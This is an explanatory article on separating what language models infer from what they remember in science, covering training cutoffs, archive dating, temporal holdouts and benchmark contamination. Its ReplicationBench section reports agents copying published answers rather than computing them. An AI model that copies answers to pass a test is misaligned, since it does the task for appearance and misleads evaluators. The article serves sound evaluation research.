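# Using open scientific archives to tell what AI models infer from what they remember

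## Memory, knowledge and inference in a model's answers

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, usually including much of the published scientific literature. When a model answers a scientific question correctly, it may have inferred the answer from evidence or remembered it from training. Anyone who hopes to use models on open problems needs to know which, because those problems have no settled answer to remember.

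Some sciences keep public, dated and nearly complete records of their work, such as preprints in physics and mathematics, clinical trial registrations and protein structures. The dates let a tester cut off the record at a chosen point and check whether a model predicts what came afterwards.

### Pretraining and the training cutoff

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a text, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the token that came next more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole training process for a model whose training data are public. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Training on a further 100 billion tokens of selected material improved the model's mathematics, code and question answering, and post-training then taught it to follow instructions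 and reason in steps. Each text leaves small changes spread across the parameters rather than a stored copy, so a model "remembers" a paper only in the sense that some prompt will make it output the paper's content.

Scientific papers make up a substantial share of this training data. *SwaFlow* (2026), which trained other models on the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, reports that the mix is about 76% web pages and 13.6% science PDFs, with a further 0.9% from the preprint server arXiv. The web pages matter too, because they include press releases and news stories about findings whose original papers a crawler may have missed.

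The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contain little or no material. Published cutoffs are approximate, partly because the cutoff can differ between sources within the same model's data. In Olmo 3, the crawl of PDFs ran to December 2024, while the arXiv data stopped in April 2023 and the Wikipedia data in March 2023. A preprint from 2024 could therefore be missing from the arXiv data but included as a PDF. *Dated Data* (2024) distinguished the cutoff a developer reports from the effective cutoff for a particular source. It traced the gaps between them to faulty removal of duplicates and to web crawls whose contents do not match the crawl date.

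Nobody outside the company can search the training data of most commercial models. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, describes its training data as a proprietary mix. Its page for one small model, *Claude Haiku 4.5*, lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of February 2025 and a training data cutoff of July 2025. Its page for a later model, *Claude Fable 5.1*, explains the reliable knowledge cutoff as the date through which knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Measured cutoffs can be earlier than declared ones. *LLMLagBench* (2025) placed the cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at September 2023, while the declared date was July 2024 and the model's own answer when asked was September 2021.

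A tester who worries about memory should use the latest of these dates, since even sparse data can include the one press release that matters. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call published cutoffs "more of a guideline than a guarantee" and treat a model's release date as the only strict bound on what its parameters can contain.

### One question, three ways to answer it

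An invented trial randomly assigns 4,000 people with heart failure to a new drug or a placebo and follows them for a year. The drug is an SGLT2 inhibitor, a class of medicine that began as a treatment for diabetes. The question is whether the trial will find a statistically significant reduction in hospital admissions for heart failure. In this example, it does.

Recall is answering from memory of the specific item or its published outcome. If the trial's abstract was in its training data, a model can answer yes without using any pharmacology.

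Field knowledge is general understanding learned from many sources, which a human expert could also fairly use. Earlier drugs of this class cut such admissions by roughly 30% in large trials, so a cardiologist who had never heard of the new trial would predict yes, and a model can do the same.

Inference is reaching an answer that was not in the training data from evidence that was in that data or in the prompt. Suppose the prompt states the size of the trial and an expected admission rate of 10% a year on placebo. About 200 of the 2,000 patients on placebo will then go into hospital, and a 30% reduction leaves about 140 in the other group. Chance typically changes the difference between two such counts by about 18, so a gap of 60 should be well above the usual threshold of roughly twice that variation.

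If the trial is reduced to 400 patients, the last two ways give different answers. The expected counts fall to 20 and 14, and chance changes the difference between them by about as much as the drug does, so the result will most likely not be significant even though the drug works. Knowledge of the class still suggests yes, while the calculation gives no. Such items are more useful to a tester than items on which every way leads to the same answer, but they do not rule out recall, because a model that had read the result would also answer correctly.

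The calculation also took its 30% from field knowledge, so inference can draw on memory. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) argues from experiments on factual knowledge that models can generalize from memorized data. Memory invalidates a test of inference only when the model remembers the outcome.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related set of terms. Memorization is near-exact reproduction of a text, comprehension is association that survives rewording, and reasoning is a search through intermediate steps whose number depends on the problem. These terms classify answers by the process that produced them, but for a test of prediction the origin of the answer matters more. A model that reports a trial's outcome in new words has gone beyond memorization by this definition, yet it has still recalled the outcome. The paper argues that accuracy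 alone cannot show which process produced an answer, and that evaluators should examine the written reasoning. That helps, but a model can also write a plausible derivation towards an answer it already has.

### Where field knowledge shades into recall

When a model forecasts a trial's result, it may legitimately use knowledge of how the drug class behaves, but not of how that trial ended. This rule is hard to apply because the same documents contain both. A review article that explains the class will also list its trials, with their results. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, encountered this problem in cancer trials. Forecasts made from only the disease and the drugs mixed the two kinds of knowledge, and there was no way to separate them using the trial's design.

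The problem gets worse with time, as specific results become part of the field's general knowledge. A model trained on text from 2026 may have learned that a class of drugs works in a certain group of patients, and the field may believe this largely because of the trial used in the test. The general statement then partly reveals the trial's result. Fair field knowledge therefore has to stop at the outcome date, the first date on which anyone could have known the answer, which often falls well before publication. A workable standard is what a competent expert could have known the day before that date.

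Some of what a model learns does not fit well under either recall or knowledge of a field. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied semantic duplicates, which are training items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They found at least one in Olmo 3's training data for every problem in MBPP, a standard set of short programming tasks. They then trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half, and by about as much on the other half, whose items had no duplicates in the extra training. Training on texts that merely resembled the benchmark produced almost no gain. Scores also did not rise on a related control benchmark, but it is a weak control because the model was near chance on it from the start.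 The gain on the second half of MuSR was not recall, because the model had not seen those answers, and it was not knowledge of a field, since it seems to have stayed within one benchmark's style of question.

Memory and inference are easier to separate in chess, because players have catalogued the well-known positions and a tester can construct others outside that catalogue. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that models working without extended reasoning fell to the level of random play in positions where their training offered little relevant material. Science has no such catalogue, and dates are the nearest substitute.

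### Three routes by which an answer arrives

An answer can reach a model through its training data, through a search tool or through the prompt.

Researchers usually call the training-data route contamination, meaning that a model's training data contains test items, their answers or close equivalents. Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*, gathered 566 reports, most of them positive, on whether particular corpora and models contained particular test sets. Contamination can also occur in post-training. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, word for word in Olmo 3's post-training data. The developers have since corrected the error.

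A model that can search the web may also find answers after its training has ended. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested programs that search the web before answering. For nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set of medical examination questions, an agent could retrieve the actual answer. Limiting the search to old pages does not reliably prevent this. Paleka and colleagues restricted a search to pages from between January and September 2024 and received one, supposedly from January, that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. The ranking of results can also reveal later events. When they searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic.

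The prompt is the route that testers most easily overlook, since they write it themselves. An input leak is a field or phrase in the prompt that was written after the outcome and reveals it, such as a database entry that a curator updated once the result was known. Providers also add text through the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that precede a user's question. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the system prompt for Claude Opus 5, which describes events later than the training data and includes the words "Claude knows about them only from this notice".

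Even the choice of question can reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a tester could already grade the question in 2025, the answer must be "no".

A tester can switch off the search tool and read the entire prompt, but has no access to a finished model's training data and so has to estimate what they contain.

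### What a single score leaves open

Suppose that a model remembers a share *m* of the test items and answers those correctly at rate *r*. On the rest it answers at its true ability *a*. Its score is then

score = *mr* + (1 − *m*)*a*.

With *m* = 0.3, *r* = 0.95 and *a* = 0.4, the remembered items contribute 28.5 points and the others 28, for a score of 56.5%. A reader who took that figure for ability would overstate it by 16.5 points. But the same 56.5% fits many other models:

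| Share remembered (*m*) | Accuracy on remembered items (*r*) | True ability (*a*) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 40% | 56.5% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 18% | 56.5% |

One equation cannot determine three unknowns, so a score alone does not establish a model's true ability. Scores can also rank models in the wrong order. A second model with a true ability of 45% that remembers only a tenth of the items scores about 50%, so it appears worse than the model in the table, whose true ability is 40%.

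Remembered answers overstate a model's true ability by *m*(*r* − *a*), where *m* is the share of questions remembered, *r* is the accuracy on those questions and *a* is the true ability. The overstatement shrinks as *a* approaches *r*. The formula also applies to answers that a model finds by searching. In the MedMCQA results of Wang and colleagues, an agent found the answer to about 24% of the questions and got about 97.5% of those right, compared with roughly 84% of the rest. If the two groups were equally hard, the leak added only about three points to the total score. A strong model's total score can therefore rise only slightly even when the model has seen many of the answers.

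In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2, an earlier model with public training data, on multiple-choice questions. On questions written from passages in those data, the smallest version scored 70–76% and the largest 80–83%. On questions about events after the model's release, they scored about 33% and 44%. This probably exaggerates the gap, because the researchers had removed every question about later events that any of three OLMo 2 models could answer without the options. The errors on familiar material also show that a model can have a fact in its training data and still get it wrong, so exposure alone does not establish *m*.

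Separating the unknowns takes further measurements. A recognition probe asks the model to identify a test item or its outcome from a partial description, which gives a rough lower estimate of *m*. Dates can be used to measure *a* directly. If every outcome came after the training data ended, and the other two routes are closed, *m* is zero and the score equals the ability. This holds only if the later items are as hard as the earlier ones and take the same form. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) shows that the form of the questions can determine whether scores drop after the cutoff.

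### Tests built on dates

A temporal holdout is a test set made only of items dated after a chosen cutoff. In a backtest, evaluators give the model only evidence from before a past date and score its answers against what researchers later published. In a prospective test, evaluators record the predictions before the answers exist.

Paleka and colleagues regard the prospective test as the gold standard, and it excludes the outcome from all three routes. But it can take months or years, so most researchers backtest. A backtest gives results immediately but depends on the cutoff, and a recent cutoff leaves few later results to test on. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for all four of its current models, so in early December 2026 a temporal holdout for them could draw on about five months of results. If that yields 50 usable items, a model with a true ability of 40% will score between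 about 26% and 54% in 95 tests out of 100, a margin nearly as large as the overstatement in the worked example.

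## Choosing a scientific archive for the test

The archive determines how many usable items a tester can get from a few months of new results, and how far the tester can trust their dates.

### What an archive has to provide

An archive needs near-complete coverage, because gaps cause two kinds of error. If the paper that confirms a prediction is missing, the tester marks a correct prediction as wrong. If an earlier paper is missing, the tester may mistake an old result for a new one and credit the model with inference when it only remembered the result.

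The archive's dates have to record when a finding became public, and the archive has to keep earlier versions of each paper. Authors revise their papers, sometimes because later work has answered their question, so the current text of a paper from 2020 can contain findings from 2023.

A tester also needs legal access to the full text or the data, to write prompts and to let others check the test. Permission to read a paper does not include permission to republish it. Under arXiv's default licence, anyone may read a preprint, but the author gives only arXiv the right to distribute it. Journals are stricter. The Astrophysics Data System (ADS), a NASA-funded index of astronomy papers, warns users that publishers often restrict the full text of the articles it lists.

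Finally, a tester should be able to score the outcomes without relying on opinion. This is possible with a measured mass or a trial's main result, but often not with whether later research "answered" a question. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) collected astronomy questions based on papers up to 2020 and compared them with later papers. Two people independently labelled the outcomes of 90 questions and agreed on fewer than half.

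### Five archives compared

Astronomers post preprints on arXiv, find papers through ADS and retrieve observations from the archives of individual telescopes. According to ADS, its index has more than 28 million records and includes every arXiv preprint. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) recorded in *Farewell to ADS…* that Science Explorer (SciX), which also covers Earth and planetary science, replaced ADS on 16 November 2026.

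ADS is unusual in measuring its own coverage. Each week its staff compare the index with Crossref, a registry in which publishers list their articles. ADS's *Content & Curation* (2025) put coverage of basic records, such as titles and authors, at about 100% for core astronomy and physics journals in November 2025. SciX describes its citations and full text outside the core journals as incomplete, so a test that includes neighbouring fields loses much of this advantage.

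The Protein Data Bank (PDB) stores three-dimensional structures of proteins and other biological molecules that researchers have determined by experiment. Most journals require authors to deposit a structure before they publish it, which keeps coverage high. It is also easy to recover what the PDB contained in the past. RCSB PDB's *Time-stamped Copies of PDB and EMDB Archives* (2026) announced a snapshot from 1 January 2026 with 246,905 structures. These snapshots have been annual since 2005. For changes between snapshots, wwPDB's *PDB Versioned Archive* has distributed earlier versions of entries since October 2017. PDBj's *PDB Entry Versioning* explains that a change to the atomic coordinates, the sequence or the chemical description creates a new major version, and that the PDB keeps every major version.

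ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry of clinical trials, has an advantage over archives of papers because it also lists trials that fail or whose sponsors never report results. Sponsors describe most trials, including the main outcome they plan to measure, before anyone knows the result. PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers, covers far more findings, but mostly as abstracts, so a tester has to extract the results from the text.

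| Archive | Coverage | Dates and earlier versions | Access | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy (arXiv, ADS, telescope archives) | Nearly all papers; most observations, often after up to a year reserved for the team that proposed them | arXiv keeps dated versions; ADS shows the current record | Preprints and most data are free; publishers restrict some journal text | Easy for measured quantities, hard for "did the field answer this?" |
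| Protein Data Bank | Nearly all published experimental structures | Annual snapshots since 2005; major versions since 2017 | Free for any use | Software compares predicted and measured coordinates |
| ClinicalTrials.gov | Good for trials under US rules, uneven elsewhere; many results are late or missing | A dated history of changes to each record | Free | The main outcome is stated in advance, but the result may appear only in a paper |
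| arXiv mathematics and physics | Very high in some fields, such as particle physics, and patchy in others | Dated versions, with gaps before November 1997 | Free to read; many licences bar republication | Software can check formal proofs; measurements have numerical answers |
| PubMed | Most major biomedical journals | Several dates per record; no public history of edits | Abstracts free to read; full text for only part of the index | A reader or a model has to interpret the abstract |

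The PDB gives the cleanest scores but supports only a narrow range of questions. ClinicalTrials.gov is the best source of yes-or-no predictions that matter in practice. Astronomy and physics allow more varied questions, as long as the tester asks only about quantities that someone later measured.

### The case for astronomy

*The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (Ferguson, LaFleur and colleagues, 2025) is a white paper from a March 2025 workshop supported by the US National Science Foundation. It argues in detail that astronomy is an "ideal proving ground" for AI systems that make discoveries on their own. Nearly all of the field's papers are on arXiv and in ADS, and its journals archive the data tables and figures. A data centre in Strasbourg supplies standardized datasets from papers that predate the open-data movement. Observatories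 also release observations that nobody has yet written up, so an AI system could do original research without new telescope time. Mistakes rarely harm anyone, and little of the data is commercially secret.

Their argument is about where to develop such systems, and only part of it applies to a test of memory. The unpublished observations help to separate inference from recall, because a model cannot have been trained on an analysis that nobody has done. The low stakes do not help with this. The complete and open literature makes dates easier to check, but it also makes astronomy one of the subjects most likely to be in models' training data.

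Some evidence suggests that AI developers collect data directly from ADS, in addition to the arXiv papers and science PDFs already common in training data. ADS (2025) reported that a surge of requests had overwhelmed its system and caused outages. Its staff blocked three subnets (ranges of network addresses) that had sent most of the new traffic, and linked the surge to AI bots that were scraping other websites at the time. This evidence is indirect because the staff did not establish who ran the bots or what happened to the data.

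An open archive lets outsiders audit the test. Anyone can look up when a result reached arXiv, and can also search for the paper in a model's training data if those data are public, as Olmo 3's are. A private archive, such as a drug company's unpublished laboratory results, is less likely to have been in a model's training data, but outsiders cannot verify its dates or the model's score.

On an open archive, the tester has to rely on dates to find items the model hasn't seen. Today's temporal holdout will probably be in the next model's training data, so the tester needs a steady supply of new items. ADS reported that its astronomy content had recently grown by about 12% a year, though journal articles grew by only a little over 4%.

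### What complete papers leave out

Even an archive of every paper would omit some of the science, because researchers leave failed work unpublished, keep some data private and settle many questions in conversation.

Unpublished failures distort test scores. Suppose astronomers search the atmospheres of 100 planets for a certain molecule and find it in 20. They publish all 20 detections, but only 20 of the 80 searches that found nothing. The archive holds 40 results, half of them detections. A model that always predicts a detection will be right for 50% of the archived results, but only 20% of all the searches.

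Records of planned research can reveal some of the unpublished work. ADS has added about 470,000 National Science Foundation awards, linked to the papers they funded, and has begun adding NASA awards and proposals. A tester could search these for projects that haven't led to a paper, though some will still produce one later. Telescope archives can also help, because they hold observations whether or not anyone published a result.

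Conversations are harder to recover, which puts the model at a disadvantage against human forecasters. An astronomer may have heard from colleagues that an instrument is unreliable, or that another group tried and failed to repeat a measurement. A model that works only from papers has no access to this information. A missing paper also does not prove a prediction wrong, because somebody may have confirmed it and never written it up.

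### Dates that mislead

A single paper can have half a dozen dates, and the wrong one can place an answer on the wrong side of the cutoff.

Revisions are the most common problem on arXiv. According to its help page *Submission Version Availability*, every version is permanent and has its own date stamp, and a link without a version number leads to the latest version. A tester who selects papers by first-submission date and downloads them through such links will give the model later text for any paper that has since been revised. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) sorted papers by first-submission date so that revised old papers would not count as new, but they warned that the text available at each cutoff "requires a separate provenance check". Testers can avoid the problem by downloading the last version from before the cutoff,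 which is usually possible because earlier versions stay public, as *To replace an article* states.

First-submission dates can also make new work look old. When an author makes several attempts at a famous proof, arXiv may ask the author to submit them all as versions of one paper, even if the content changes entirely. A correct proof from 2025 could then carry a first-submission date of 2019. Authors also add to some review articles for years under one identifier. When authors split a long paper, one of the shorter papers keeps the old identifier.

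The delay between preprint and journal publication has the opposite effect and makes old work look new. ADS merges the two versions into one record, and its *Comprehensive List of Solr Fields & Operators* defines the searchable "date" field as the publication date. A paper posted in November 2024 and published in June 2025 can therefore appear to be a result from 2025, even though a model with a training cutoff in December 2024 could have read it. ADS also updates a preprint's references from the publisher's list, so references added during peer review may seem to have been in the original preprint.

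Many results become public before any paper does. Physicists at CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in a seminar on 4 July 2012. The two papers reached arXiv on 31 July and appeared in a journal in September. The outcome date is therefore 4 July. A test that used the journal date would treat the discovery as unknown for about ten weeks after newspapers reported it. In medicine the gap is often longer, since companies announce trial results in press releases and doctors present them at conferences months before the full paper. Neither arXiv nor PubMed reliably records these events, so the tester has to search for them item by item.

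Archives also add records late. Mao's frozen set had 1,891 later papers, from 2021 to 2026. A rebuild for the same window returned 2,384, or 26% more, because ADS had since indexed older papers. Some delay is routine, because ADS takes in astronomy journals weekly and physics journals about every three weeks, and for most journals it waits until an article has volume and page numbers. It also adds old material in bulk, such as about 105,000 records from Earth-science conferences.

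A larger set of later papers can change the scores. Mao rescored ten questions against a set that broader queries had made 2.4 times as large, and four labels changed. Two questions gained an answer. Another lost its match because the judging model saw only the eight papers closest to each question, and the additional papers had displaced the relevant ones.

Late additions may also bring hindsight into the earlier papers. In November 2025, ADS was finishing work to add about 500,000 highly cited publications. If ADS adds a 2010 paper because researchers later cited it heavily, the paper will appear in any set of "past" papers that a tester builds now, while an uncited paper from the same year may still be missing.

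Citation counts introduce hindsight more directly. One of Mao's comparison methods generated questions about the most-cited papers from before 2021, but it used ADS citation counts from when Mao rebuilt the set, which included citations from later years. In effect, this selected papers already known to have become important. Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *PRESCIENCE*, a forecasting benchmark built on 98,000 AI papers, by recalculating each author's publication and citation counts as of the paper's publication date.

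Any other field that curators or authors update needs the same treatment. For instance, sponsors on ClinicalTrials.gov replace the planned enrolment with the actual number, which can reveal how a trial ended. The time stamp on a PDB file shows when someone last modified it, so a correction can make an old structure look new.

### Freezing the corpus

Once the tester has chosen an archive and a date rule, the set of papers or data should stop changing. Mao published the search queries and filtering rules, with a script that rebuilds the corpus from them. This avoids republishing the papers, but the growth from 1,891 to 2,384 shows that a list of queries does not fix a corpus. A tester who wants others to be able to repeat the test should do the following:

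1. Save every query in full, with the name of the service, the date of the search and the rules for removing duplicates and incomplete records. The move from ADS to SciX makes this more important. ADS has told users that old links will redirect and that saved libraries will carry over, but an old query may still return different records.

2. Save the identifier and version number of every item. Two corpora of equal size can have different members, as Li and colleagues point out, so anyone who rebuilds the corpus should compare identifiers rather than totals.

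3. Write down the date rule before looking at any outcomes. The rule should use the earliest public date of a result, including preprints, press releases and talks, and should specify where the cutoff day itself belongs. With a cutoff of 1 July 2024, Li and colleagues counted that day as past and took later papers from 2 July to 31 October, so their nominal three months covered almost four.

4. Store the text as it stood at the cutoff, and recalculate citation counts from citing papers with earlier dates. Leave out any field whose history is unavailable.

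5. In a prospective test, leave a gap between the predictions and the period that will decide them. Mao froze 200 questions on 17 August 2026 and will count only papers from January 2027 onwards, because many papers that appear in the first months will already have been under way. The search for those papers will not run before 2031, after the period has closed, which also gives ADS some time to catch up.

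6. Compute a hash of each file and publish it somewhere that records the date. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. Matching hashes show that nobody has altered the file since publication. They cannot show that it was free of later information to begin with.

7. Run automated checks whenever the data change. Mao's software confirms that nothing in the past corpus is dated after the cutoff, that the evidence behind each question is equally old, that the period for later papers starts after the cutoff and that every paper retrieved for scoring falls after it. It also confirms that the judge cited only retrieved papers, that questions match their labels one to one and that the published scores follow exactly from those labels. The date checks rely on recorded dates, so they will pass a paper from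 2020 whose text dates from 2023. Someone should also read a sample of the past corpus and look for mentions of later events.

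## How existing science benchmarks leak

Most published science benchmarks are fixed lists of questions with no frozen corpus or date rule, and anyone can usually download the questions with the answers. How those answers reach a model depends largely on where the questions came from.

### Where the questions come from

Experts wrote new questions for GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), so the leaks began only after the benchmarks came out. GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, meant to be hard to answer even with a search engine. HLE has 2,500 questions from more than a hundred fields. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes how the usual protections failed. Both benchmarks require registration on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets, but some users uploaded open copies. Both also contain a canary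 string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find the dataset in their training data and remove it, but some users cut the string from their copies.

Other benchmarks take their questions from the literature. AstroMLab 1 (2024) has 4,425 multiple-choice questions that a language model generated from *Annual Review* articles on astronomy. The wording is new, but each answer is in a published review that was probably in most models' training data. A high score is therefore evidence of astronomy knowledge but not of inference. RealMath, which turns theorems from arXiv papers into questions, can add new papers as they appear, though models have not scored lower on papers published after their training cutoffs. SciPredict and BrainBench, which test models on the results of experiments, avoid leakage only when the experiments are newer than the model.

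A model may be unable to reproduce the details of a paper it was trained on. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Agents for Autonomous Scientific Discovery in Astrophysics* (Xu, Bolliet and colleagues, 2025) introduced CosmoPaperQA, a set of 105 questions that cosmologists wrote about five influential papers. Google's Gemini answered 16.2% correctly from memory, while the best system that could look up passages in the papers reached 91.4%. One of the five papers, which reports the main 2018 results of the Planck satellite, was very probably in Gemini's training data.

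Public exams leak through their official solutions. Lama, Das and colleagues (2026) collected 300 free-response problems from the 2017 to 2026 US astronomy olympiads for *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned 67% of the marks, but the problems and solutions are public, so the researchers could not rule out contamination. Comparing older and newer exams would not settle this, because they vary in difficulty and topic. The scores were also uncertain because another language model graded the answers. When the researchers switched the grader from GPT-5 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, one small model's score rose from 33% to 49%.

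*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) asks AI agents, which are models that can run code and use other tools over many steps, to reproduce published results in astrophysics. The team chose 20 papers and wrote 111 tasks with numerical answers, mostly with the help of the papers' authors. An agent receives the paper and its data and has up to six hours. The published papers contain the answers, so the team removed those numbers from the text. When they left the numbers in, some agents scored at least 15 to 20 points higher because they copied the results, often after several failed attempts to compute them.

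The team also tested for memorized results by stopping the agents from running code and asking for their best guess on every task. The seven models guessed correctly on 1.8% to 8.3% of tasks. Ye and colleagues concluded that leakage was not a concern, though they warned that these rates are not a strict upper bound. The rates look less reassuring next to the models' full scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model, scored 22% with code and 5% by guessing. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 14% and about 8%, so guesses could account for more than half of its full score.

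Some correct guesses may reflect knowledge of the field. One task is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions, and nobody could work out the answer, 864,268, without the data. Another is to find the masses at which merging black holes are most common, and a specialist could give rough values without any calculation.

The table lists the best scores with their dates. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so current scores are probably higher.

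| Benchmark | Questions | Released | Best score | Evidence of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 448, written by experts | 2023 | Above 90% on its hardest subset (late 2025) | Search agents reached copies for 1.9–4.2% of questions |
| HLE | 2,500, written by experts | 2025 | 25% without search, 44–51% with it (mid-2025) | Search agents reached copies for about 3.4% of questions |
| AstroMLab 1 | 4,425, generated from review articles | 2024 | 85% (2024) | Answers are in published reviews |
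| CosmoPaperQA | 105, written by experts from five papers | 2025 | 91% with the papers, 16% from memory (2025) | Answers are in published papers |
| US astronomy olympiad set | 300, from public exams | 2026 | 67% (2026) | Solutions are public; effect unknown |
| ReplicationBench | 111 tasks from 20 papers | 2025 | 22% (2025) | Models guessed 1.8–8.3% of answers without computing |

### Which subjects are most exposed

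MMLU, an older benchmark, has thousands of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, many of them from practice exams on the web. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, took nine questions from each subject and searched for them online. They flagged a question if the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8% of the 513 questions. STEM subjects had the highest rate, at 18.1%, and the humanities had the lowest, at 10.3%.

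The ranking is less secure than these percentages suggest, because they represent 31 of 171 STEM questions and 12 of 117 in the humanities, a gap small enough to be chance. Half of those 12 came from philosophy. A question's presence on the web also does not prove that any model trained on it. The audit estimated that contamination adds 5.4 points to STEM scores by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a constant of 0.4, not by measuring the effect directly.

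The audit's other two experiments give conflicting results on whether STEM is worst affected. When Reddy M and Karmakar reworded 100 further questions to describe their key subjects indirectly, accuracy fell most in law and ethics, by 19.8 points each, compared with 8.3 in biology and 5.1 in mathematics. But STEM again ranked first in a test that hid one wrong answer option and asked models to restore it. The rewording results also contain an unexplained inconsistency. The average fall is 7.0 points across models but 11.5 across subjects, although both averages should come from the same answers. The audit is good evidence that many MMLU questions are online with their answers, but only weak evidence that science is worse affected than other fields.

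### Verbatim copies and forgetting

Researchers can measure the effect of a leak by deliberately adding a benchmark to a model's training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on web text with up to 3,162 added copies of the MATH test set, 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. With up to ten copies, accuracy stayed close to that of models trained on clean text. At around 100 copies, accuracy jumped to nearly its maximum. It fell to almost zero when the team reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, because the models had memorized the solutions without learning the mathematics.

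Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. After training on a single copy of the test set, almost every model had a lower loss on it than the team estimated clean training could achieve with unlimited computing power. The team made that estimate by extrapolating a curve from five small models. The lower loss did not yet produce more correct answers.

Long memorized answers are also fragile, because one wrong token can lead the model away from the memorized text. The team raised the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models, compared with a factor of about two in models that had seen ten copies or fewer. Multiple-choice answers are much shorter, so a model that has memorized them has fewer chances to make a mistake.

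Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, planted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks in training data and reached a more reassuring conclusion. They measured training in units of about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount that the influential Chinchilla study had found efficient. After one unit, four copies of each question raised the accuracy of a model with 774 million parameters from 49% to 65%. They also showed a smaller model some questions 144 times between the first and second units, but its advantage on those questions disappeared after five more units of training on clean text.

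The same thing happened in a larger model, OLMo-7B. Inserting four copies of the benchmark questions partway through its training raised accuracy by 17 points on average. Continuing with clean text for 13% of the remaining training then removed 87% of that gain. Many recent models train for more than ten units, which leaves plenty of time for the effect of an early leak to fade. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found considerable forgetting, although the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after five further units.

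To reconcile these findings, *The Contamination Paradox* proposes that the amount of a test set a model memorizes depends on the model's capacity (its number of parameters) and its incentive (how much memorization reduces the training loss). The incentive grows with the dose, which is the benchmark's share of the training tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model, with 344 million parameters, trained on about 6.9 billion tokens. One copy of the MATH test set has 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of that model's training data. The same 100 copies would make up about 0.002% of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens.

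By this account, a few stray copies in a very large model's pretraining data should matter little. But the evidence for models of that size is indirect. The largest model in these experiments with planted copies had 7 billion parameters, and larger models memorize text from fewer copies.

To forget leaked text, a model must also train on new text afterward, and leaks in post-training come near the end of training. Spiesberger and colleagues found copies of ZebraLogic in the data for reinforcement learning, the last stage of Olmo 3's training, so the model had little later training that could make it forget them.

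### The same problem in different words

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for strings of words that match a test item, which misses semantic duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues searched by meaning, using a model that converts texts with similar content into similar lists of numbers. They compared test items with all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, and a language model then judged whether the closest matches posed the same task. Besides the MBPP duplicates, they found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

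A semantic duplicate can be field knowledge rather than an unfair advantage. For example, one MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which is a common programming exercise.

The 20-point gain on MuSR came from training only on duplicates. To test a more realistic proportion, the team trained three models on 10,000 examples, of which 500 were rewritten MuSR problems, four for each of 125 test items, and the rest were ordinary. Olmo 3's data contained no natural duplicates of MuSR, so the team based this proportion on the frequency of MBPP duplicates in those data. On the other 125 test items, which had no duplicates, accuracy was 10 to 11 points higher than after training on ordinary examples alone. For Olmo 3, part of this difference arose because the model trained without duplicates became less accurate.

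The effect varies between benchmarks. Training on rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles gave almost no benefit, and the most heavily altered version lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Training on duplicates of MBPP problems also raised scores on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%, which suggests that the model improved at programming in general.

None of these benchmarks tests science. Science questions probably have semantic duplicates too, since textbooks and lecture notes repeat standard problems with different numbers, but the effect could be much larger or smaller.

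### Answers found by searching

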